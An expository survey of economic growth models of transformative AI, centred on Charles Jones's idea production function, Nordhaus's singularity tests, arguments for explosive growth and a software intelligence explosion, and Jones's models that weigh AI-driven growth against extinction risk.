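# Charles I. Jones and the economics of transformative AI

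## Idea-based growth and the first economic studies of a singularity, 1995 to 2019

Charles I. Jones, who goes by Chad, is an American economist at Stanford University. He studies why economies grow over the long run, and his answer centers on ideas, meaning designs, recipes and methods that everyone can use once somebody has found them. In mid-2026 he went on leave to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, has also reported that he was appointed to a Federal Reserve task force.

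In his 2026 essay *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones asks what happens if machines can perform every task a human can, including research. If machines can find new ideas, and new ideas make better machines, growth might explode. Jones also thinks the same technology might kill everyone, which raises the question of how much danger that growth would be worth.

"Explosive growth" usually means growth about ten times faster than today's, and many authors set the threshold at 30% a year. A "singularity", in the strict sense, means that output becomes infinite at a finite date. Some authors use the terms differently.

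Several other researchers recur in this debate. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, wrote an early economic study of the singularity. Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia, and Philip Trammell, an economic theorist, surveyed what growth models imply about advanced AI. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, models how fast AI could accelerate its own progress. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together at the research group Epoch AI, assessed the arguments for and against explosive growth.

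### Why growth needs ever more researchers

Around 1990 the leading theory of growth came from Paul Romer. In his model a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate, and doubling the researchers doubles that rate. Economists call this a scale effect. It does not match US data. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, but growth did not speed up.

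Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, turned this into a general test. US growth rates show no large lasting changes. So whatever a model treats as the cause of long-run growth should show none either, unless several changes happen to cancel out. Many of the models then in use failed. In a companion paper, Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, repaired Romer's model instead of discarding it. The repair is an equation for how research creates ideas, the idea production function:

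dA/dt = S^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas and S is research effort, which we can think of as the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how new ideas rise with effort, and a value below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old discoveries help, as calculus helped physics, and negative if the easy discoveries were made first and the remaining ones take more work. Romer's model is the special case φ = 1.

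The long-run growth rate takes a few lines to derive. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g = S^λ / A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, a growing stock of ideas pushes this fraction down and growing research effort pushes it up. The growth rate holds steady only when the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. With research effort growing at rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g, so

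g = λn / (1−φ)

If λ = 1, φ = −2 and research effort grows at 1% a year, ideas grow at 1% divided by 3, or a third of a percent a year. Living standards grow at the same rate if income per person rises one for one with ideas.

In semi-endogenous growth models, growth comes from people doing research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on parameters that policy can hardly change. A research subsidy raises income but does not permanently raise the growth rate. Because the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%, lasting growth in income per person needs a growing population.

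US income per person has grown at about 2% a year, much faster than a third of a percent. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributed most of the gap to changes that cannot go on indefinitely: more schooling, better use of talent, and a rising share of people in research. Population growth accounts for only about a fifth of US growth since 1950. Jones concluded that growth could slow markedly once the other sources run out, but that AI might avert this by augmenting or even replacing people as researchers. S in the equation would then no longer depend on how many people are born.

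The predictions of these models depend on φ, and the best-known evidence on it comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* uses the accounting identity that the growth rate equals research productivity times the effective number of researchers. Growth and the number of researchers are both measurable, so research productivity can be calculated by dividing the first by the second. For the US economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has, if anything, declined. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, or roughly 5% a year.

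Bloom and colleagues also studied individual industries, products and firms, because defenders of the older theories could explain the aggregate figures by arguing that each line of research was as productive as ever and the economy was simply spreading its researchers over more products. Their main example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found research productivity falling nearly everywhere they looked, including in crop yields and medicine, where the product stays the same and the spread of researchers over more products therefore explains little of the decline.

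These figures give a rough value for φ. If λ = 1, research productivity falls (1−φ) times as fast as the stock of ideas grows. Research productivity fell by 5% a year while productivity grew by somewhat under 2%, so 1−φ is near 3 and φ is near −2, the value used in the example above. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while chip density grew by some 35%, which gives a φ of about 0.8. So φ may vary a great deal between fields, and a single value for the whole economy may be a poor guide to research on computing.

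### Nordhaus's search for warning signs

Nordhaus started instead from the predictions of a singularity that computer scientists had been making for decades, based on falling computing costs. He estimated that these costs fell 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, and asked what would have to be true of the economy for this to matter. He circulated a first draft in 2015. The revised version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), treats the substitution between information and everything else as the central issue. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another.

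He considered two routes to fast growth. The first is through demand. Suppose an economy produces information and handicrafts, and only information gets rapidly cheaper. If σ is above 1, buyers purchase so much more information as its price falls that its share of spending rises, and total growth approaches growth in the information sector. If σ is below 1, information's share of spending shrinks, and total growth approaches the slower growth of handicrafts. In either case, total growth cannot exceed that of the fastest sector, so the demand route can produce rapid growth but not a singularity.

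Nordhaus checked this route against US spending on 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012. On the whole, categories with falling prices lost a little of their share of spending, which suggests that σ is below 1. The resulting drag on growth was only about 0.1% a year.

The supply-side route has no ceiling. Here firms combine labor with "information capital", whose productivity improves at a constant rate h. If σ in production is above 1, firms keep shifting toward the improving input, and capital's share of income climbs toward 100%. Output then depends on capital alone, and capital is itself something the economy produces. In the limit the growth rate is

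g = h + s × (Y/K) − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest, Y/K is output per unit of capital and δ is depreciation. Since Y/K rises at rate h forever, growth keeps rising too, even though technology never improves any faster than before. With σ below 1 the logic reverses: capital's share falls toward zero, labor becomes the bottleneck, and growth in income per person dies out.

To see how long this might take, Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labor, h = 10% and σ = 1.25. Growth became extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages were growing 200% a year by year 80, although almost all income by then went to the owners of capital.

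Nordhaus's "Singularity" is looser than the mathematical one because output in this model stays finite at every date. He dated it to the point when growth passes 20% a year, then looked for signs that the US economy was on such a path.

| Nordhaus's test | Result in the 2017 revision | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|
| σ between labor and capital above 1 | Ambiguous: estimates cluster around 1 | – |
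| Rising productivity growth | Negative: about 1% a year in 2000–2014, well below the 1950s peak | – |
| Rising capital share of income | Weakly positive: up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 100 years |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | – |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Weakly positive, though the share of computers fell recently | Over 100 years |
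| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | Negative | – |

Two of the six tests passed, both weakly. In the simulation, growth crosses 20% when capital's share of income crosses 80%. Nordhaus expected the share to reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, if the recent trend continued. The first draft's results were slightly less favorable to the singularity. *Failed Singularity Model*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, reported that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign.

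The negative results are more convincing than the dates. The dates rest on straight-line projections, an odd choice for a process defined by acceleration, and the data stop between 2012 and 2015. Nordhaus conceded that nobody understands well why capital's share has risen. Housing and measurement problems may explain much of the rise.

He also responded to the objection that runaway growth would break the laws of physics. Production needs energy and materials, but the amount needed per unit of output can fall as fast as output rises. The energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of roughly ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers.

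### Automation when every task is essential

The French growth theorist Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University and Charles Jones brought the two lines of work together in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began more than 200 years ago. A revised version appeared as a book chapter in 2019. In the introduction, Aghion and colleagues refer readers to Nordhaus's 2015 draft for a detailed discussion of the singularity "from the standpoint of economics".

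They took their task-based model chiefly from Joseph Zeira and from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In it, output combines many tasks, and machines do the automated ones while people do the rest. In Zeira's simple version σ equals 1, and income per person grows at g/(1−α), where g is now the growth rate of technology and α is the share of tasks that are automated. If technology grows at 1% a year, raising α from one third to two thirds doubles growth from 1.5% to 3%. This version implies that two centuries of automation should have produced ever faster growth and an ever larger share of income for capital, but growth and capital's share were both roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

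To fix this, Aghion and colleagues set σ below 1, so that every task is essential. This brings in the "cost disease", an old observation by the economist William Baumol. Farming and manufacturing became enormously more productive, so their share of the economy shrank and spending moved to services such as teaching and nursing, where productivity improves slowly. Growth, in the chapter's words, depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

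A small calculation shows how much this can limit output. In an economy with two equally important tasks and σ = 0.5, total output only doubles if machines become infinitely good at one of them. If there are many equally important tasks and machines become infinitely good at 90% of them, output rises only tenfold. Jones later called the slowly improving tasks that limit output "weak links", and he and the economist Christopher Tonetti measured them.

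But automation could continue, with machines taking over a fixed fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. Workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks, so labor per remaining task grows exponentially. Capital spreads over more tasks, but it also accumulates. Growth settles at θ/(1−σ) a year. With σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year yields 2% growth. Even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%, growth stays constant and workers keep a positive share of income.

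This is a strong argument for expecting AI to affect growth much as past automation did, and even people who take explosive growth seriously have said so. Trammell praised the result in a report in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2023 public evaluation of the chapter. He found it surprising that perhaps the most reasonable simple account of past automation is one in which near-total automation changes nothing.

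The result also undermines one of Nordhaus's tests. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, capital's share of income rises for a long time before leveling off below 100%. We would therefore see a rising capital share both on the way to a singularity and if growth never changed.

The same mechanism works in research. A fixed number of researchers, concentrated on fewer and fewer tasks, can sustain growth as a growing population does in Jones's 1995 model. Trammell objected that the chapter assumes a steady pace of automation, though that pace presumably depends on research too.

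### Two types of growth explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguished two outcomes if machines take over everything. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the strict sense. Trammell and Korinek adopted both labels in *Economic growth under transformative AI* and credited them to the chapter by Aghion and colleagues.

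Full automation of goods production gives Type I. Output is then technology times capital, Y = AK, and the growth rate rises for as long as A does. Trammell pointed out that A need not grow exponentially for this to happen. With a constant population and Jones's idea production function, ideas accumulate ever more slowly, but they still accumulate, so the growth rate of output keeps rising.

Full automation of research can lead to Type II. Machines replace people in the idea production function, so dA/dt = K × A^φ. If capital grows in step with ideas, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+φ). Growth is then steady if φ is 0 and fades if φ is negative. If φ is positive, growth accelerates and A reaches infinity in finite time. With φ = 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, this takes 100 years. The chapter also models a superintelligence that improves itself, with a similar condition for a singularity.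 Bloom and colleagues' aggregate estimates put φ well below 0, which would rule out a singularity through automated research.

A combination of the two is harder to rule out, and it does not require full automation. Let α be the weight of machines in making goods and β their weight in research, and let ideas raise the productivity of people and machines alike. A Type II explosion then occurs if

β / [(1−α)(1−φ)] > 1

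At φ = −2, the pessimistic value, equal weights of just over three quarters in both sectors are enough for explosive growth. Ideas raise output, some of that output becomes machines, and the machines produce more ideas. This second feedback loop can outpace the growing difficulty of research. As α approaches 1, the left-hand side grows without limit, so full automation of both sectors leads to explosive growth whatever the value of φ. Trammell thought that this "could have been the paper's headline result" and complained that the chapter never quite states it.

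Trammell also found an error in the proof for this case and several smaller mistakes, none of which overturned the main conclusions. Jones and his coauthors agreed with all of the evaluators' points and posted a corrected proof. The other evaluator, the economist Seth Benzell, questioned the assumption that people always save the same share of income. In his own work, automation moves income from young workers, who save, to older owners of capital, who spend, and this can leave later generations poorer.

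The partial-automation result requires σ = 1, as in Zeira's model, where enough machine work can always make up for scarce human work. If σ is below 1 and humans still do some tasks, those tasks hold back the whole economy, and Aghion and colleagues stressed that the same bottlenecks can prevent an explosion in research. The case for explosive growth therefore depends on either easy substitution or the automation of every essential task, and they plainly doubted both. Trammell thought they were too quick to treat these obstacles as decisive. He also dismissed the objection that infinite output is impossible, since exponential growth cannot physically continue forever either, and economists routinely model it.

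Nordhaus's model overlaps only partly with that of Aghion and colleagues. His limiting growth equation is the same as theirs for full automation of goods, technology times capital with technology still improving. But he reaches it by setting σ above 1, while they keep σ below 1 and automate all the tasks. His first test is therefore much less decisive, because an economy with a low σ can still explode once machines can do every essential task. Nordhaus also assumes the rate at which technology improves, so his model cannot include the loop from machines to ideas.

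In his 2017 revision, Nordhaus mentions models with that loop, in which knowledge produces more knowledge. He refers readers to two of Jones's 1995 papers for the models' shortcomings and notes that his own mechanism is different. In his introduction to the final version of 2021, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, he still concludes that the singularity is not near. He credits other economists with a "soft version" of the hypothesis but mentions neither Jones nor Jones's chapter with Aghion.

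## Models of explosive growth built on Jones's equations, 2020 to 2025

Between 2020 and 2025 several researchers used Jones's idea production function to argue that AI might well cause explosive growth. Their argument is compatible with his best-known finding, that ideas are getting harder to find, because population growth limits research effort in his model only while people do the research. If machines do it instead, research effort can grow with output, since an economy that produces more can also build more machines.

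### The feedback loop

Suppose machines replace people entirely, both in making goods and in research. Let K be the stock of machines and A the stock of ideas, so that output is Y = AK. If the economy invests a share s of its output in new machines, and we ignore depreciation, the stock of machines grows at the rate

g_K = s × Y/K = s × A

Research effort is now proportional to K. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, Jones's equation makes the growth rate of ideas proportional to

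K / A³

So research effort has to rise eightfold each time A doubles to keep ideas growing at the same rate. A population growing at 1% a year takes about two centuries to grow eightfold. Machines take less time for each eightfold rise, because every new idea also makes them multiply faster. If the growth of ideas ever settled at a constant rate, A would still be rising, so machines would multiply ever faster, K would grow faster than A³, and growth would speed up again.

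Together, the two equations imply that K eventually rises in proportion to A⁴. When A doubles, the economy has 16 times as many machines, produces 32 times as much and grows twice as fast. On this path, an economy initially growing at 10% a year reaches infinite output after 50 years. With φ = 0, it takes 30 years. The value of φ therefore affects how quickly growth accelerates, but not whether it does.

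Aghion and colleagues' 2017 chapter already implied this result. Much of the later work asks what happens if part of the loop is missing.

### When machines take over only production or only research

Trammell and Korinek first circulated their survey in 2020, issued it as a working paper in 2023 and revised it in September 2025. They take the task-based model from Aghion and colleagues and the idea production function from Jones's 1995 paper, writing β for 1−φ. They sort possible outcomes by what machines take over.

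Automating production raises growth under almost any standard assumptions. Machines can then build more machines, so output grows exponentially even if technology stands still, and at an increasing rate if technology improves. Even if machines never get cheaper, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying a machine that does all human work, as long as somebody can build one at some price.

Scarce natural resources weaken the result, but growth can still be fast. If land and other resources earn a fixed 5% of income, long-run growth is 1/0.05, or 20, times the growth rate of technology. If technology improves by 1% a year, the economy would then grow by 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital earns a third of income.

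Automating research alone does much less. People still make the goods, so output is proportional to A × L, where L is the number of workers. The stock of machines grows in step with output, and research effort grows in step with the machines. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to

A^(λ−(1−φ)) × L^λ

This keeps growth going with a constant population only if λ/(1−φ) is at least 1. Bloom and colleagues estimate this ratio at about 1/3 for the US economy. With that value, and a population growing at 1% a year, Trammell and Korinek find that replacing every researcher with machines raises long-run growth only from a third of a percent to half a percent a year.

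There could still be a large temporary boom. They calculate that if AI software matched the efficiency of the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. A boom in research might also speed up the automation of production, which would make the acceleration permanent.

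Trammell and Korinek also discuss theories that contest Jones's account. Bloom and colleagues' data give only the ratio λ/(1−φ), so λ and 1−φ could both be high or both be low. If both are close to zero, ideas are hardly getting harder to find, and extra researchers add very little, perhaps because experiments have to happen one after another. This would limit the speed of automated research. In other models, firms pay for research only if they can profit from an invention before a rival replaces it, and faster progress leaves them less time to do so. Either mechanism could prevent an explosion that starts in research, but neither would prevent growth from accelerating once machines take over production.

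The survey gives no probabilities. It mentions unpublished work by one of its authors showing that Nordhaus's conclusions still hold with data up to 2025. But if the acceleration starts in research, these models predict little warning in economic statistics, so the lack of warning signs is weak evidence against an acceleration.

### Why steady growth may not last

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, challenged the view that growth of about 2% a year is a natural default because it has lasted for more than a century in the United States. Population growth is slowing, so semi-endogenous theory predicts that economic growth will slow too unless something replaces human researchers. Jones also concluded this in 2021.

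Davidson's other argument comes from much older history. For thousands of years, more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960, according to figures in Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). This feedback loop broke down around 1900, when families in richer countries began having fewer children. AI that can replace workers would restore it, because more output would mean more AI workers, and they would produce more ideas.

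Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. He tentatively put its probability this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. That estimate predates ChatGPT and is mainly of historical interest. His theoretical point that constant growth is a special case within Jones's model, and so requires an explanation, has held up better.

### Three arguments and nine objections

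Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) made the most systematic assessment, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They counted growth as explosive when world output was at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries from a crash. Davidson's definition is nearly the same.

Their first argument is the feedback loop. They write output as A × K^b, where b measures how output responds when everything that investment can increase, including AI workers, increases together. Growth explodes if

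λ/(1−φ) + b > 1

Aghion and colleagues give this condition for the case in which machines do all the research. With Bloom and colleagues' ratio of 0.32, b only has to exceed 0.68. If doubling all the factories, machines and workers doubles output, b is 1.

Their second argument does not depend on new ideas. If the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, a common estimate, computing hardware to match it would cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. An economy that saved at least 20% of its income would then grow by more than 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots.

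The third argument concerns a one-time jump in output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that with σ = 0.5 and infinitely good machines in 90% of tasks, output rises tenfold if workers stay in their original tasks and a hundredfold if they can move to the remaining 10%. A hundredfold rise over about 18 years would mean average growth of 30% a year. They trust this argument least, partly because the world's computing hardware at the time could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, which is far from infinitely good machines.

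They then rated nine objections by how likely each was to block explosive growth:

| "Unlikely" to block it | "Very unlikely" to block it |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Research proves harder than expected |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | People prefer human-made goods and services |
| Slow automation | Earlier technologies did not accelerate growth |
| Difficulty in aligning AI | Physical limits |
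| Official statistics miss the growth | |

Several of these objections are versions of the bottleneck argument. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a pessimistic case in which people insist on human labor for a quarter of all tasks and σ is only 1/3, and find that output still rises eightfold. That is enough for explosive growth only if it happens within about eight years, so their reply depends on fast deployment as well as the size of the increase. Land and energy seem less restrictive. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times the energy people use to the Earth, and the share of habitable land that is built up could grow by a factor of nearly 100.

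Erdil and Besiroglu disagree with Aghion and colleagues about slow automation. In the 2017 chapter by Aghion and colleagues, growth stays constant because machines take over a fixed fraction of the *remaining* human tasks each year, so automation never finishes. Erdil and Besiroglu instead suppose that machines take over 1% of the *original* tasks each year, so automation finishes after a century. Growth is slow at first and then becomes extremely fast, because the last tasks to be automated are the bottlenecks that held back all the others. Data on past growth cannot easily settle which assumption is right, since both are compatible with a slow start.

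They worry even less about ideas getting harder to find. If returns to research are worse than Bloom and colleagues estimated, b has to be higher for the feedback loop to work. But the argument about the cost of digital workers would still hold even if technology stopped improving.

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that, given AI that can do most or all tasks, explosive growth this century was about as likely as not, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. They did not put the probability much higher because the prediction relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

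### Whether human tasks run out

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh examined whether automation would ever be complete. In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do more complex tasks as technology advances. If complexity has no limit and enough of the economy's work is highly complex, people always have work left to do and wages may rise forever. If complexity has a limit, machines can eventually do every task and run the economy without people.

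When Korinek and Suh fitted the ceiling case to economic data, wages in the model rose at first, then fell and stagnated at a low level. Trammell and Korinek think the initial rise is robust but doubt that today's data can be used to predict wages after full automation. They do expect a ceiling. People keep inventing new kinds of work, but all of it uses a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and machines with those abilities could do it too.

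### Returns to research on AI software

The economy-wide value of λ/(1−φ) hides large differences between fields, as the evidence on chips suggested, so the researcher Daniel Eth and Davidson studied AI software alone in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI does all the research on AI while computing power stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

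In Jones's equation, research effort S is then proportional to A, which now stands for the quality of AI software. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−(1−φ)), so progress accelerates only if

r = λ/(1−φ) > 1

The parameter r is roughly the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Eth and Davidson cite Jones's 1995 paper and Bloom and colleagues in support of this setup.

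Their toy example illustrates the condition. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, hence two months. There are then two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and progress fizzles out. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and if this pattern continues, software becomes infinitely good after eight months in total.

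A simple way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho questioned this shortcut in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods. The ratio is sensitive to noise, and better statistical methods show how uncertain the estimate is. Eth and Davidson report that Epoch AI's central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The table compares Epoch's central estimates with values derived from Bloom and colleagues' data. The last column assumes that λ = 1 and that the number of AI researchers doubles whenever the technology does.

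| Field | r | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1/3 | 4 times as long |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 39% shorter |
| Computer chips | 5 | 43% shorter |

At r = 1/3, the much lower value for the economy as a whole, a first doubling that took one month would be followed by doublings of 4, 16 and 64 months. But most of the software estimates are close enough to 1 that modest errors could reverse the conclusion. The chess, logic and linear programming results also come from software unlike today's AI. Eth and Davidson relied largely on judgment when they raised their best guess for AI to between 1 and 4, mostly to account for new capabilities and improvements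 made after training.

A more basic problem is that computing power grew enormously during the years these estimates cover. Researchers use it to run experiments, so some of the progress credited to them may be due to better hardware. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power experiments need and that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. Forethought reports that Eth and Davidson considered 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range after allowing for limits on computing power.

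A follow-up paper builds the bottleneck into the equation. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give cognitive labor a weight α in research and computing power the remaining 1−α, so that

r = αλ/(1−φ)

If both matter equally, r falls by half, and the estimate for image recognition drops from 1.4 to 0.7. Davidson and Houlden's own median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They see about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating after AI takes over the research. Their formula sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labor and computing power to 1, so enough cognitive labor can always make up for scarce computing power. They acknowledge that this assumption is important and put little faith in their exact numbers.

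A later forum post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, goes further, arguing that the data are weak, the models are misspecified, and the evidence for r above 1 is suggestive at best. It proposes targeted experiments instead. This seems right to the extent that historical data mix the effects of researchers and computing power, because an experiment could vary one while holding the other fixed.

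### Automated research or broad automation

Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that people in the AI industry put too much weight on automated research. As *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarizes their historical evidence, R&D has contributed only about 20% of labor productivity growth. They also argue that research jobs are harder to automate than they look, since much of the work requires acting independently, handling several kinds of information and keeping track of long projects. By the time AI can do all of that, they argue, it can do most other jobs too, and those are worth far more in total.

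The 20% figure is hard to compare with Jones's model, in which ideas drive all long-run growth in income per person. His A includes every useful idea, whether or not it came from what statisticians count as R&D. The argument about timing is stronger, though it assumes that AI companies could not automate their own research well before the rest of the economy. They might, because software research requires no robots and is the work they know best.

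Erdil and Besiroglu later described a similar future in the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They dismissed an intelligence explosion as implausible but expected the economy to eventually double every year or two, with advanced AI arriving in 2045 or later. Their view is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's finding that automating production is the more reliable route to explosive growth.

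Forethought, which is on the other side of the dispute, reaches a similar ranking. It gives AI-written software about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating AI progress by itself, AI-designed chips about 65%, robots that build chip factories about 80%, and all three together about 90%. These are informal guesses that leave out regulation and other human obstacles. For the robots, Forethought cites Davidson's 2021 report and Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 paper for the argument that doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, and that any improvement in their design makes the next doubling faster.

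## Weighing growth against extinction risk, 2016 to 2025

Most models of explosive growth leave out the possibility that the technology driving the growth kills people. Jones had studied dangerous inventions for years before he applied that work to AI in 2023.

### Why richer societies want more safety

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, considered technologies that can cost lives, such as engineered viruses. The paper's simplest model, which Jones had already circulated in a 2013 draft, is a game of Russian roulette. Each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the generation. The danger is worth taking if, approximately,

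g > v × π/(1−π)

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

As people get richer, v tends to rise. An extra dollar matters less to them, but a year of life still contains everything they enjoy, so they will give up more dollars for it. How quickly v rises depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls. If γ is below 1, v stays constant and research can continue forever. If γ is 1 (log utility), v rises slowly, and if γ is above 1, v rises quickly. In both cases people eventually become rich enough that they no longer accept the risk, and growth stops.

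Jones later put v at about 6 for the average American. With γ = 2, doubling consumption raises v to 13. For research that adds 2% to consumption, this lowers the highest acceptable chance of disaster from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 650.

Research can also save lives, so Jones built a second model with two kinds of ideas, one for consumption and one for safety. His idea production function applies separately to each. As people get richer, the best policy moves researchers and workers toward saving lives. This shift can slow consumption growth, for example from 4% to 1% a year, but consumption never stops rising. The people in the model care only about themselves, so the result does not depend on concern for future generations.

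### Whether faster growth could lower total risk

The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this framework to human extinction in *Existential risk and growth* (2020). In his model, a larger economy creates more danger, while spending on safety reduces it. Societies spend little on safety when poor and a lot when rich, so the risk first rises and then falls. We may be living in the dangerous middle, a "time of perils". Faster growth raises the annual risk at first, but according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), it can still be worthwhile because it reduces the number of dangerous years.

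Trammell then joined Aschenbrenner on a new version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which starts with a case in which the annual risk depends only on the level of technology. A growing civilization passes through each level once, and the danger it faces there is the annual risk multiplied by the time it stays. If a dangerous stage carries a 1% annual risk and lasts 50 years, humanity has about a 61% chance of surviving it. Doubling the speed of growth shortens the stage to 25 years and raises the chance to 78%. Stagnation is the worst choice because even a small annual risk makes extinction nearly certain if it lasts forever.

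This argument assumes that protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace and only the dangerous technology accelerates, which makes survival impossible when it would otherwise be possible.

They next add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. The annual risk is now proportional to

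A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. With β above α, a society that puts all its gains from new technology into safety becomes safer. At first the planner gives up nothing and the risk rises. Later people are rich enough that lost consumption hardly matters, and the risk falls. If γ is above 1, it falls fast enough to leave a chance of surviving indefinitely.

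In their simulation, the annual extinction risk is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. The parameters are illustrative, but such a small gain suggests that modest policy failures could outweigh it.

The conclusion also depends on where the danger comes from. In Jones's Russian roulette model, discovering new technologies is dangerous and living with existing ones is safe. Faster growth then brings the same discoveries forward and leaves the total risk unchanged. If discoveries become more dangerous when people make them faster, acceleration raises the total risk. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this, but argue that the safest growth rate is still above zero if existing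 technology poses any risk at all. A race to build AI plausibly fits the case where speed adds danger, since developers in a hurry have less time to test each system.

Rivalry between countries is another problem. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that governments may build dangerous weapons for fear that others will conquer them, however rich their citizens are, in which case wealth would do little to end the time of perils.

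In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize a growing literature for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that growth and survival conflict only when growth is already faster than the safest rate. In the 2024 version, they name Jones as assuming that the two conflict.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. The paper appeared in a journal in 2024. Jones thanked Trammell, Davidson, Korinek and Tom Houlden for comments. Houlden later wrote with Davidson about a software intelligence explosion.

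Suppose society runs the AI for T years and then switches it off. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Consumption ends up e^(gT) times its initial level, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and consumption stays constant afterwards.

One more year of AI adds g to consumption, measured as a fraction of its current level. It also brings a probability δ of losing life, which is worth v. Society should therefore continue as long as δ × v is below g, and stop when

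v = g/δ

The size of the population and the discount rate cancel out, because they scale the gains and losses equally.

To apply the rule, Jones needed today's value of v. US agencies value a life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. This way of valuing life draws on earlier work, including a 2003 study by Nordhaus of the contribution of better health to living standards. Jones also cites Nordhaus's paper on the singularity as one model of how AI could affect growth.

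If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. With log utility, v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, with today's consumption set to 1. The logarithm has to reach 4, so consumption has to rise about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. Humanity has a 67% chance of surviving that long. For comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today, which takes about 4.5 years, and the chance of survival is 96%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take γ = 1.5 as a central estimate from the economics literature, which in Jones's formula gives about 8 years and a 92% chance of survival.

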